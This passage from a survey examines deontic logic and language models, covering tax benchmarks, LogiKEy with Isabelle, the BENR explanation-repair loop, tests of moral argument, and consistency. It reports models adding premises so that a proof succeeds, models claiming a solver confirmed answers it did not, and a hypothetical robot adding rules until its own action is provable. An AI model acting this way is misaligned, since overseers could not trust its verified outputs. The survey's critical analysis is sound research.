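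Real tax returns are harder. In 2025, the best models tested on *TaxCalcBench* calculated fewer than a third of its federal returns correctly. *Law and Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on returns from the same benchmark. GPT-6 got 38% completely right on its own and 66% with web search. Claude Fable 5.1 got 40% on its own and 48% with web search.

GPT-6 did far better when it translated the official tax forms and their instructions into a program. The program got 95% of returns right at the first attempt and 100% after GPT-6 corrected it using a separate set of solved returns. Claude Fable 5.1 raised its program's accuracy from 55% to 92.5% by debugging it. The comparison with the unaided models is not exact, because the two seem to have been tested on different numbers of returns. The benchmark has 51 returns, but the percentages are consistent with 50 for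 the unaided models and 40 for the programs.

Still, a few missing returns can't explain so large an improvement. The best current models can evidently turn a large body of written rules into working software, at least when the rules are clear. Tax forms are easier to translate into code than statutes, because officials have already done much of the interpretation and broken the calculation into numbered lines.

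### How much of this is deontic reasoning?

Alice's program contains no symbol for obligation or permission. It determines which definition she meets and which rates apply, then does the arithmetic. A duty appears only when someone reads the result as the amount she must pay. Every step of the calculation would be the same if the rules determined a bonus that the government paid her.

A business-class passenger with four checked bags gets two of them free, and the program tries every pair of bags to find the cheapest option. The Michigan question is about which court hears a case. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of legal tests that includes SARA, lists defeasible, temporal and numerical reasoning among the types of reasoning in SARA.

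Dou and colleagues classified the errors in cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed every time. In zero-shot tax computation, 52% involved wrong facts about the case, 35% the wrong rule and 13% arithmetic. In zero-shot housing law, 93.5% involved the wrong rule. None of their categories covers confusing a permission with a duty or mishandling a conflict between duties.

DeonticBench leaves out a set of RuleArena problems that is closer to deontic logic. In these, the model must decide whether proposed basketball trades are *allowed* under the league's rules and, if not, which team's transaction breaks them. Among DeonticBench's published examples, the immigration bond comes closest to a contrary-to-duty case, since it concerns a broken promise. But the model has to decide only whether the appeal succeeds, not what anyone ought to do after the breach.

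Dou and colleagues use "deontic reasoning" in a broader sense. They define it as reasoning about obligations, permissions and prohibitions under explicit rules, and in the later paper as applying explicit rules and policies to the facts of a case. This use is reasonable, because Alice has a legal duty to pay a particular amount and cannot work it out without the definitions and the arithmetic. Exceptions matter too, since Holzenberger and colleagues count 50 provisions in SARA that contain an exception or a substitution.

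DeonticBench tests whether a model can work out which duties someone has, while the tests of basic inferences give the model the duties and check whether it can work out what follows from them. A model could do well at either and badly at the other, so a high score on DeonticBench would not show that it handles Ross's paradox or Jones's situation sensibly.

DeonticBench also does not measure formal normative consistency, since it marks each case separately. Sadowski and Chudziak come closer by adding contradictory facts to SARA cases, for example that a couple files both jointly and separately. The four most accurate models usually ignored the conflict when calculating the tax, giving the same answer as for the original case 63% to 76% of the time. When asked only to check the facts, the same models reported 75% to 83% of the contradictions.

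## Language models paired with theorem provers

The tax programs in DeonticBench calculate what someone owes without using a symbol for obligation. Other systems divide the work the same way but add a deontic logic. A language model translates a text into formulas containing O and P, and a theorem prover determines what follows from them. Provers reason correctly where models make logical mistakes, but they need the model's translation because they cannot read English. Dou and colleagues name two systems from 2023, Logic-LM and Faithful Chain-of-Thought, as early examples of the general design.

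### One prover for many logics

Building a good prover for a single logic takes a lot of expert work, and there are many deontic logics. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework that avoids this work by defining each logic inside higher-order logic, which can make general statements about properties and functions as well as about individual things. Good provers for higher-order logic already exist, so a tool such as the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL can reason in any logic defined this way.

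The definitions follow the possible-worlds semantics directly. "Ann returns the book" becomes a property that some worlds have and others lack. OA becomes the property that a world w has when A holds at every world v that is ideal relative to w:

OA = λw. ∀v (Rwv → Av)

Here λw means "the property of being a world w such that", and Rwv means that v is ideal relative to w. Adding the condition that every world has at least one ideal world gives SDL. For a dyadic logic, a ranking of worlds replaces R. Defining one such logic takes about 30 lines of code, and logicians have proved that a formula is valid in that logic exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic.

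A developer then writes a theory, such as a formal version of a law, on top of the logic. If the theory gives absurd results, the developer can change the logic underneath it. Benzmüller and colleagues illustrate this with the EU's data protection law, combined with a duty from an agreement between a company and a customer:

- The company ought to process personal data lawfully.
- If it processes data unlawfully, it ought to erase them.
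- It ought to be that if the company processes data lawfully, it keeps them.
- The company has processed some data unlawfully.

This example has the same structure as Chisholm's puzzle. In standard deontic logic (SDL), the first and third sentences imply a duty to keep the data, and the other two imply a duty to erase them. A prover in Isabelle found the contradiction within milliseconds. Since everything follows from a contradiction, it also proved an unrelated obligation to kill Mary. The contradiction does not arise in a dyadic deontic logic that ranks worlds.

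Changing the logic is sometimes harder. For their work on the AI Act, Lawniczak and Benzmüller also embedded a logic of agency, which can express what a particular person ought to bring about. Isabelle proved most of its axioms, but the tool that searches for logical models found none, so they could not confirm that the embedding was consistent.

Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto (2026), in *Many Logics, One Methodology*, defend the freedom to change the logic, because a fixed foundation can hide assumptions from the people who build on it. For example, some mathematical libraries define 1/0 as 0 for convenience, which makes it a theorem that dividing by zero gives a number. They also acknowledge that many proofs of LogiKEy's embeddings exist only on paper, and that researchers have just begun to check such results by machine.

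### Repairing an explanation until the proof succeeds

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino combined LogiKEy with two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, both now old. Their dataset, BENR (Bioethical Explanations and Normative Reasoning), has 103 items. Each item contains some premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how the premises lead to the conclusion. The system handles an item in four stages:

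1. The model translates the item into the chosen logic and drafts a proof.
2. Isabelle checks the syntax and tries to derive a contradiction from the premises and the explanation.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the model sees the failed step and rewrites the explanation. The process then starts again, for up to three rounds.

The repair loop comes from *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2025), which improves on an earlier system from *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024). In one of the 2025 paper's examples, the premise is that a man and a woman are sitting on a park bench, and the conclusion is that there are people outside. The explanation adds only that the two are at the park. The proof fails because no formula connects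 men and women with people, or parks with being outside. The model can fill this gap by adding obvious facts.

Most of the explanations verified in that study had been repaired first. On the hardest of its three datasets, Isabelle verified 7% of DeepSeek-V3's explanations at first and 73% after at most ten rounds of repair. Repairs mattered less in BENR. With KD, GPT-4o's verified explanations needed an average of 0.60 rounds of repair, so at least 40% of them passed without any.

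### The feverish patient

In one BENR item, a patient severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The other premises are that you should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment.

According to the explanation, the refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, and the benefit is a reason to treat. But the patient is not mentally competent, so the refusal does not express an autonomous decision and no longer counts as a reason. The reason to treat remains. Philosophers call this an undercut, because the patient's lack of competence cancels a reason instead of outweighing it.

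None of the four logics in the study has a symbol for "is a reason for". In first-order logic, which has no special symbols for duties, GPT-4o wrote the phrase as a predicate. In KD, it used a single letter for a whole sentence such as "the benefit is a reason to treat". In the dyadic logic that ranks worlds, it began with a conditional duty but switched to a single letter during the repairs. Such a letter has no logical connection with the duty to treat, so the model had to add sentences to connect them, and it did not manage this in any of the three logics.

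The proof succeeded only in Carmo and Jones's logic, where GPT-4o wrote both reasons as conditional duties. GPT-4o also added a sentence to the explanation stating that the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. Its symbolic form was "given that the refusal is not autonomous, treatment is obligatory". The refusal is not autonomous, so the duty to treat follows by factual detachment.

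Farjami and colleagues see this as the model pushing a logic beyond its usual range. A less favorable reading is that the model added the conclusion as a conditional rule, which gives the answer without using either of the original reasons. Quan and colleagues' system removes sentences that the proof does not use from the final explanation. If the BENR system does the same, its verified explanation would omit the conflict between autonomy and wellbeing, which was the point of the example.

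The repair also differs from the one about the park, which relied on the common knowledge that parks are outside. Whether doctors should treat an incompetent patient who refuses treatment is the moral question that the explanation was supposed to answer.

### Why the simplest deontic logic came first

KD with GPT-4o verified 77.67% of the explanations, the best result in the study. The table gives the number of verified items, worked out from the published percentages:

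| Items | First-order logic | KD | Ranking of worlds | Carmo and Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic (5) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Common sense (10) | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Default assumptions (17) | 12 | 13 | 11 | 15 |
| Relations between modalities (24) | 11 | 22 | 14 | 15 |
| Bioethics (47) | 6 | 36 | 18 | 39 |
| **All, GPT-4o (103)** | 41 | 80 | 53 | 77 |
| **All, DeepSeek-V1 (103)** | 44 | 79 | 62 | 63 |

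With GPT-4o, KD beat Carmo and Jones's logic by only three items and trailed it by three on bioethics. KD's lead came from the category on relations between modalities, which includes inferring that something is permitted because it is obligatory. KD has that inference as an axiom, so part of its advantage there comes from how the logic is defined.

The dyadic logics also have more complicated notation, and the models made more syntax errors with them. DeepSeek-V1's error rate was 19.4% with Carmo and Jones's logic and 7.8% with KD. If each error caused a failure on one item, this difference would explain 12 of the 16 items by which KD was ahead. GPT-4o's error rate was 12.6% with the logic based on a ranking of worlds, 5.8% with Carmo and Jones's logic and 1.9% with KD.

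BENR barely tests KD's weakness with broken duties, because none of its categories is about them. The paper does not report how many items contain a broken duty, and the dataset is due to be released only upon publication. A few of the 13 euthanasia cases, which are the most complex, could contain one.

The category on modalities includes both factual and deontic detachment. KD allows both if the model puts the "ought" in the right place, whereas each of the dyadic logics blocks or restricts at least one, so KD proves more. Proving more leads to a contradiction in Jones's story, but it helps on a test where every conclusion is supposed to follow.

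If BENR did contain cases like the one about data protection, the second stage would detect that the formulas contradict each other in KD. In Quan and colleagues' system, the model then has to revise the formulas until the contradiction disappears. But nothing is wrong with the original rules, so the revised formulas would misstate the law.

First-order logic did worst overall because it verified so few of the bioethics items. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding O and P, because the prompts also differ in how much detail they require. The prompts for first-order logic break each sentence down into events, with separate predicates for who did what to whom, while those for KD have the model use one letter for a whole action. A more detailed translation can make a proof fail in more ways, for instance when the model describes the same event differently in two sentences.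 First-order logic was the best of the four on common sense, where such details may help.

### What a successful proof establishes

A successful proof shows that the conclusion follows from the final set of formulas, but those formulas may be false or may misrepresent the text. Quan and colleagues warn that a false axiom such as "all animals are mammals" can help prove a theorem. Their system prompts the language model to check such generalisations against world knowledge, so this safeguard relies on the language model, not the prover.

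BENR does not test whether the system can reject a conclusion that doesn't follow. The paper describes no items with such conclusions, so a system that proved every conclusion would score 100%. The contradiction check guards against contradictory premises, from which any conclusion can be proved, but not against an extra premise that makes the desired conclusion follow.

Researchers could measure this by reversing the conclusions. For the feverish patient, the system would have to explain why you ought *not* to give the treatment. A model could add the premise that a patient's refusal always takes precedence, and Isabelle would verify that explanation too. If many reversed items passed, the 77.67% would mostly reflect the model's freedom to add premises.

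Farjami and colleagues state in a footnote that they make no moral claim about how the cases should turn out, and that they study what explains a decision, whatever it is. Valid explanations of two opposite verdicts are acceptable for that purpose but would be a problem for a doctor who wanted advice.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, did include examples whose conclusions do not follow. They relabelled statements about confidentiality agreements from an existing dataset by strict logic, which changed 71 labels from "follows" to "neither follows nor contradicts". In one example, an agreement covers information disclosed in any form, and the statement is that confidential information may include things said aloud. Strictly, the statement follows only with the further assumption that speaking is a form of disclosure. Most lawyers would presumably accept that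 assumption without comment, so a prover that rejects the inference is correct but not very helpful.

Five models translated the agreements into first-order logic for Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true. The translations sometimes added rules that were not in the agreements. For a clause about returning materials on request, the formulas included permissions and continuing obligations that the clause doesn't mention.

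Wang and colleagues also asked the models to give the solver's verdict themselves. The models often reported that a statement followed from the agreement, or contradicted it, when Z3 found neither from the same formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3% for gpt-oss-120b to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. A model's claim that a prover confirmed its answer is therefore unreliable unless the prover actually ran.

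The models' own verdicts matched the labels more often than Z3's did, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness to the logic. But they counted programs that did not work as errors for Z3, which happened in 23.6% of DeepSeek-V3.2's cases. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is also uncertain. They report an accuracy of 83.0% for Claude's own verdicts and 74.5% for Z3 with Claude's formulas, but their breakdown of Z3's errors adds up to only 12%, which would make Z3 more accurate than Claude.

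### Translating a law when experts disagree

Horner and colleagues compared models' translations of the Australian telephone rules into defeasible deontic logic with a translation by experts. This logic combines obligations and permissions with rules that can override one another. The closest match came from a version of GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the telephone rules. It wrote 45 logical rules, 36 of which fully matched one of the experts' 52.

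In this comparison, the models had trouble with the conditions of rules and the choice of terms, but they never confused a duty with a permission or a prohibition. Some mismatches with the experts' version were not mistakes. For example, the telephone rules require a company to explain how it sets priorities when a customer asks for urgent treatment. Several models wrote a rule for this and lost marks because the experts had left it out.

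The experts' version is only one possible reading. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same part of Australia's Copyright Act and agreed on the meaning of about 3% of the rules. After they settled on a common set of terms, agreement rose to between 26% and 53%. A model that differs from one expert may therefore be no further from the law than another expert would be.

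The choice of formalism can make some translation mistakes harmless. With the answer set programs of Gupta and colleagues, for example, it would not matter if a language model put the "ought" in the wrong part of a conditional duty.

### What the pairing leaves to people

Language models can do much of the translation that held back earlier logic-based machine ethics. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder can translate only four or five pages of law a day. A model's draft could save much of the coder's time, even if an expert had to correct it.

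Researchers in the earlier programmes also wanted proofs to control what machines do, which is harder to combine with automatic repair. In Benzmüller and colleagues' design, a separate reasoner assesses an AI system's proposed actions before the system carries them out. The hospital robots proposed in 2006 would pause when the prover could not decide. When a proof fails in the BENR system, the model can change the explanation and try again. A robot that worked this way could keep adding moral rules until its proposed action could be proved permissible.

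The obvious safeguard is to let the model supply facts and drafts but not approve new norms. For contracts, Wang and colleagues suggest that when a conclusion does not follow, the solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the answer, and a lawyer would decide whether to accept them. In the feverish patient's case, a doctor could accept, reject or add an exception to the rule that treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous.

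## Tests of moral argument beyond logical form

A theorem prover can show that a doctor ought to treat a feverish, confused patient who refuses treatment, given the premise that treatment takes precedence over a refusal that is not autonomous. But someone first has to notice that the patient's confusion matters and find a principle that applies to it. *Position* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) argues that most tests of moral reasoning in language models neglect these steps.

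One proposal distinguishes matching people's moral values from applying moral norms. To match values, a model must predict P(j | q, π), the probability that someone in population π would give judgment j on moral question q. To apply norms, it must produce a judgment on q and a justification that validly derives that judgment from the principles of a given moral theory T and the morally relevant features of q.

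A model can match people's values without being good at moral reasoning, and vice versa. Suppose 80% of people would refuse to push someone in front of a trolley to save two others. A model that predicts this figure matches their values, even if it cannot explain the refusal. A model that applies utilitarianism correctly may conclude that pushing is right, and therefore disagree with most people.

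According to Kierans and colleagues, researchers often measure values and report the result as moral reasoning. A common tool is Moral Foundations Theory, which describes the concerns behind people's moral intuitions, such as care, fairness and loyalty. A high score for care shows that a model treats harm as important, but not which verdict it would reach or why. A utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone, while a Kantian refuses to use one person merely as a means, however much harm that would prevent.

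The definition of applying norms suits some theories better than others. In utilitarianism, one can derive a verdict from a principle. In virtue ethics, the standard is what a person of good character would do, and it is unclear what a valid derivation from that standard would look like.

### Recovering premises and conclusions

To test the second ability, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The articles cover consequentialism (which judges acts by their results), deontology (which holds that some duties do not depend on results) and virtue ethics. One argument has these premises:

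- People have a right not to be used merely as a means to good results without their consent.
- This right forbids using someone's body, work or talents for the benefit of others, as when surgeons kill a person for their organs.
- The right explains why one may divert a trolley towards one person but may not kill someone whose body is needed to save the others.

The conclusion is that nobody may use another person's body, work or talents in this way. In a forward question, the model is given the premises and has to state the conclusion, and a backward question is the reverse. The prompt normally includes the encyclopedia passage. Another language model compares the answer with the gold label.

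The score, F1, combines precision, the share of the model's claims that match the gold label, and recall, the share of the gold claims that the model found. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. If a model lists three conclusions, including the only expected one, precision is 1/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.5.

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, partly because of how answers were scored. On forward questions, models often listed three to six conclusions when the gold label contained one. A model that always included the right conclusion in such a list would score only 0.29 to 0.50. Some answers also lost marks for splitting a conclusion in two. For example, one gold conclusion is that deception and promise-breaking are wrong even when they cause no pain, and a model that stated this separately for each could score zero.

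#### What the instructions changed

Kierans and colleagues then varied the instructions for five newer models. Telling a model how many premises to give had the largest effect. It raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on backward questions from 0.488 to 0.665, and three other models gained about 0.15 each. Explaining what counts as an argument also helped most models. With the theory named in the prompt, GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.586 to 0.660 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.552 to 0.663.

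Each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the instructions that suited it best. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best condition for each model after seeing the results. One set of instructions, given to every model, raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.58. Stating the number of premises clarifies the task but also gives a hint, since a person reading an argument does not usually know in advance how many premises to look for.

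The results are easiest to interpret when the model may give only one conclusion, because F1 is then the share of correct answers. GPT-5.1 scored 0.667 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.200. Gemini's first choice therefore usually did not match the expected conclusion, though the judge may have rejected some answers for being too general.

#### Memory or inference

Removing the encyclopedia passage from forward questions barely lowered the models' scores and often raised them. Gemini's scores rose by 0.13 to 0.27. Kierans and colleagues infer that models reconstruct these well-known arguments from memory and that the passage sometimes interferes.

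The model still sees the premises, so it could find the conclusion without remembering the argument. In the argument about using people, the conclusion largely repeats the first two premises, so a model could find it by paraphrasing. Backward questions without the passage would test memory better, since many premises could support the same conclusion. New arguments that appear in no encyclopedia would be better still.

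#### How far to trust the scores

One model, Qwen3.7-Max, generated all the gold arguments, and a single annotator built the final set. Human review could remove bad arguments but did not add good ones that Qwen had missed. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed only moderately with a human rater, with a Cohen's κ of about 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Claude also took part in the follow-up experiments, so it graded its own answers there.

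No people have taken the test, so nobody knows what a good score is. The task also doesn't test whether a model can recognise new cases to which a norm applies, which is part of what Kierans and colleagues mean by applying norms. For example, a model that recovers the argument about using people has not shown that it can recognise a new case in which someone is being used.

### Reasons in particular cases

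MoReBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests reasoning about moral dilemmas. Philosophers wrote criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma, and a language model judges which criteria an answer meets. Scale Labs reports that models met over 80% of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes, but fewer than half of those about logical process.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) attribute many of the lost marks to the marking criteria. Some criteria combined several demands, and others fitted only one line of argument, although the benchmark's rules required them to be general. Zhu and Lazar had two language models rewrite the 44% of criteria that broke this rule, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

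However, the revised test barely distinguishes between models. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models can analyse structured dilemmas well. The new criteria may also be too easy.

Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write criteria themselves. Lists from three leading models covered 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, and a list from the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B covered 86.2%. Unlike F1, this measure does not penalize irrelevant points, so a long list of common considerations would score well. These results show that models know what tends to matter in moral dilemmas, but not that they can identify what matters most in a given one.

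In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues tested how well six models identify the relevant facts in a moral problem, compared with laypeople and professional philosophers. On standard short dilemmas, the models generally did better than the laypeople. When the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people at finding them. Most tests of deontic reasoning resemble the short dilemmas, because they give the model only the facts and rules it needs.

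The premise about the trolley supports its conclusion abductively rather than deductively, by offering the best explanation of our judgments about cases. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) reports that open models are persistently weak at abductive moral reasoning. Tests based on deontic logic would miss this weakness, since that logic covers only what follows necessarily.

### Consistency and moral quality in the same models

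No published study appears to have measured how a model's formal consistency about duties relates to the quality of its moral judgment. The closest studies test other kinds of consistency, and their measures of quality are open to doubt.

#### Training a model to argue well

Some researchers, including Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, treat consistency as a minimum requirement for moral competence. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested in *Consistency Is Not Validity* whether consistency and judgment improve together. They trained a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each dilemma, the solver Z3 confirmed that a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs, and received a reward for the ones it preferred.

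The table shows the results in %. The last column is for the untrained model with four chosen examples in its prompt:

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3 | 44.0 | 26.8 |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2 | 7.5 | 29.0 |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 | not tested |

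Training halved the number of verdicts that depended on the order of the options, but the other measures stayed flat or got worse. The model also used "must" and "should" much more often, because it favoured arguments containing those words when judging. This resembles the keyword bias that Park and colleagues described.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues count the last three rows as measures of validity. The second of these is arguably another measure of consistency, because it records how often the model supports each side of the same conflict when that side tells the story, and two opponents cannot normally both be in the right. If so, training improved one kind of consistency and left another unchanged. Only the fables have reference answers, and choosing a fable's moral is closer to interpreting a text than to deciding what someone ought to do.

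The experiment is still good evidence that a model can become more stable under reordering without showing better judgment on the other measures. The researchers trained one small model once in each of three set-ups and got the same broad result each time.

#### Keeping to one moral theory

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) measured whether models relied on the same moral theory throughout four steps of reasoning. Answers that kept to one theory agreed with the benchmarks' labels 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.8% for answers that switched at every step. The consistent answers' agreement rate was 6.7 points higher for GPT-5 but 2.2 points lower for Llama 3.3 70B.

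By contrast, in an experiment with six OpenAI models given step-by-step prompts, accuracy was 60.8% when the models could draw on any theory and 53.4% when they had to use only one. The lower figure is an average over five theories, some of which probably imply answers that differ from the labels, so a drop is not surprising.

Neither result is about formal normative consistency, because a person can use two moral theories without contradicting themselves. For example, they might say that a lie would break a promise and also hurt a friend.

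#### Rewording and accuracy

*SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024) compared models' consistency under rewording with their accuracy and concluded that the two are independent. It measured accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense, so the accuracy figures do not measure moral judgment.

The conclusion is also too strong for a sample of nine models. The published scores give correlations of about 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.62 on HellaSwag. The HellaSwag correlation is fairly large and only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

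#### Stability without a measure of quality

Other studies measure only how stable moral verdicts are. Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. The answers fitted a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets of questions. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or how the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models ranked physical harm as worst and disloyalty as least bad, as most people do. A model can therefore match people's values on average even when its individual answers depend on the order of the options. The models answered without reasoning first, which may have made their answers less stable.

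*Incoherent by Design* reports a higher rate of inconsistency, with contradictions in up to 78% of answer pairs. That is seven of nine pairs, all about lying to a mother with dementia. In the published example, both prompts end with the question of whether "this" is morally correct, but "this" means lying to her in the first prompt and telling her the truth in the second, so opposite answers would be consistent.

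van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Small edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, but the four models also disagreed with themselves in 4% to 13% of cases when the text stayed the same. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Verdicts were least stable in morally ambiguous cases, where a change of verdict is less clearly a mistake.

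Readers of that forum also post verdicts, so researchers could check whether the more stable models agree with readers more often. This would measure how well models match people's values, but measuring the quality of the models' judgment would require cases where experts had assessed both the reasons and the verdict, along with reworded versions of each case to test consistency.

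## Arguments about whether consistency matters to moral judgment

Philosophers disagree about whether good moral judgment requires consistency, and about whether consistency is enough for it. An experiment that measured both consistency and quality of judgment could show whether the two are correlated in language models, but not whether consistency should count when we assess a moral reasoner.

### Finding an error without knowing the answer

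The simplest argument for consistency is that if a set of verdicts cannot all be true, at least one is false. Someone who believes both that Ann must vote and that she need not has made a mistake, and we can know this without knowing the voting laws where Ann lives.

Contradictions show the minimum number of errors a reasoner has made. Suppose a model answers 100 pairs of equivalent yes-or-no questions and contradicts itself on 30 pairs. One answer in each of those pairs is wrong, so at least 30 of its 200 answers are wrong. The actual number may be much higher, because both answers in a matching pair can be wrong. Similarly, a model that accepts "not permitted, so not obligatory" but rejects "obligatory, so permitted" has made a mistake whether or not axiom D is correct, provided that "permitted" means the same in both.

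The American philosopher Harry Gensler built a theory around requirements of this kind. In *Formal Ethics*, Gensler (2002) distinguishes formal principles from material ones. A formal principle contains only variables, logical words and abstract terms such as "ought" and "believe". "Evaluate similar cases similarly" is formal, while "don't steal" is material because it mentions a particular kind of act. Gensler expects formal principles to be largely uncontroversial, so that a utilitarian and a Kantian could both accept them.

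Logic is the model for this, since people with opposite beliefs usually agree about which arguments are valid. Only five of 178 philosophical arguments in Gensler's logic textbook depend on a disputed principle of logic. That figure gives less reason to expect agreement in deontic logic, where experts still disagree about steps as basic as factual detachment.

Gensler tests formal principles as logicians do, by looking for absurd consequences. The reasonable-sounding principle "If you believe you ought to do something, do it" implies that someone who believes they ought to torture prisoners should torture them. Gensler therefore prefers principles that forbid combinations, such as "Do not combine the belief that you ought to do something with a failure to do it." The would-be torturer can comply with this principle by giving up the belief. Principles of this form imply that something has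 to change, but not what.

Universalisability is the requirement to make similar judgments about similar cases. In Gensler's version, a difference between two cases can justify different judgments only if we can describe it without proper names or words like "I". "It's wrong for others but fine for me" therefore fails unless the speaker can point to a general difference.

The requirement that moral judgments be universalisable is easy to satisfy. Someone who applies "don't lie" to friends but not to strangers is inconsistent, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out, that person can become consistent by adopting the principle "don't lie to your friends". The new principle's fault, if it has one, is that it is partial. Universalisability alone also does not exclude a rule that punishes people with red hair, because having red hair is a general property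 and formal ethics does not define which properties are morally relevant.

The golden rule, which tells us to treat others as we want to be treated, is more demanding. It requires whoever made the rule about red hair to consider whether they would accept that punishment in the same position. A fanatic might say yes. In *Ethics and the Golden Rule*, Gensler defends the golden rule but argues against reducing all of morality to it.

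### Why a cruel code can be consistent

A prison's code could say that guards ought to beat any prisoner who complains and that doctors ought not to treat the injuries. This code is consistent in SDL because both rules are true in a model whose only ideal world is one where a prisoner complains and everyone obeys. The prisoners' suffering doesn't affect this result. Bringsjord and colleagues' method is neutral in the same way, since it would let a hospital's robots follow J* as faithfully as O*.

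David Hume thought that logic cannot derive duties from facts alone, which would mean that it cannot rule out a cruel moral code by deriving better duties from the facts. In 1739 he complained that writers on morality begin with claims about what *is* the case and then move, without explanation, to claims about what *ought* to be. Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, gives the example that "I ought to do this" does not follow from "God commands me to do this". The argument becomes valid if we add "if God commands something, I ought to do it", but that premise is itself a moral principle.

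In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior challenged the claim that no "ought" follows from an "is". Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, presents the challenge as a pair of arguments:

- Tea-drinking is common in England. Therefore, either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- Tea-drinking is *not* common in England. But either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

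Both arguments are valid. If the "either-or" sentence is a moral claim, the first argument derives a moral claim from a fact about tea. If it is not a moral claim, the second argument derives a moral conclusion from two non-moral premises.

Pigden replies that the argument's validity does not depend on the moral words in the first conclusion. We could replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" and the argument would still be valid. We learn nothing from it about what anyone ought to do, just as we learn nothing about hedgehogs from the altered version.

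Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law*, offers a more general answer. In terms of ideal worlds, it works like this:

1. Take a model in which some purely descriptive premises are true.
2. Keep all the facts the same, but change which worlds count as ideal. The premises remain true, because they do not depend on which worlds are ideal.
3. If some change of this kind makes the moral conclusion false, then the premises can be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

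The only exceptions are conclusions that are true whenever the premises are, whichever worlds we choose as ideal. The conclusion of Prior's first argument is one, because the fact about tea is enough to make the "either-or" sentence true. His second argument is not a counterexample, because its premises are not purely descriptive. If tea-drinking is uncommon, the "either-or" sentence is true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot.

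The exceptions do not help much with deciding what to do. One is "she cannot do it, so it is not the case that she ought to", which removes a duty instead of creating one. Another is "A is necessary, so A is obligatory", which Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, raised against an earlier proof. This inference yields only duties that nobody could break, such as the duty in SDL that it rain or not rain.

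This does not mean that moral claims are mere opinions. Pigden observes that we also cannot deduce claims about the future from claims about the past, and nobody concludes from this that claims about the future are neither true nor false. But a theorem prover that starts with the facts about a prison will not derive the conclusion that the guards ought to stop the beatings unless somebody also supplies a moral premise.

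### Two reasoners and ten patients

Consistent moral judgments can be worse than inconsistent ones. In a simple example, ten patients are in severe pain, and their cases are alike in every morally relevant way. Each ought to get an expensive painkiller. Clara follows the rule "never give expensive painkillers" and refuses all ten. Daniel has no clear rule, and he treats eight patients and refuses the other two for no good reason.

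| | Clara | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Pairs of patients who get the same verdict | 45 of 45 | 29 of 45 |

Clara is perfectly consistent and always wrong. Suppose an auditor knows that the ten cases are alike but does not know the right verdict. Since the same verdict must be right for all ten patients, Clara has made either no mistakes or ten, and Daniel has made either two or eight. Checking for consistency therefore shows that Daniel, the better reasoner, has made at least two mistakes, but gives the auditor no evidence against Clara.

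Consistency can still be an advantage. Let *q* be the probability that a reasoner's usual verdict is right, and suppose it is the same for both. The expected number of mistakes is:

- Clara: 10(1 − *q*)
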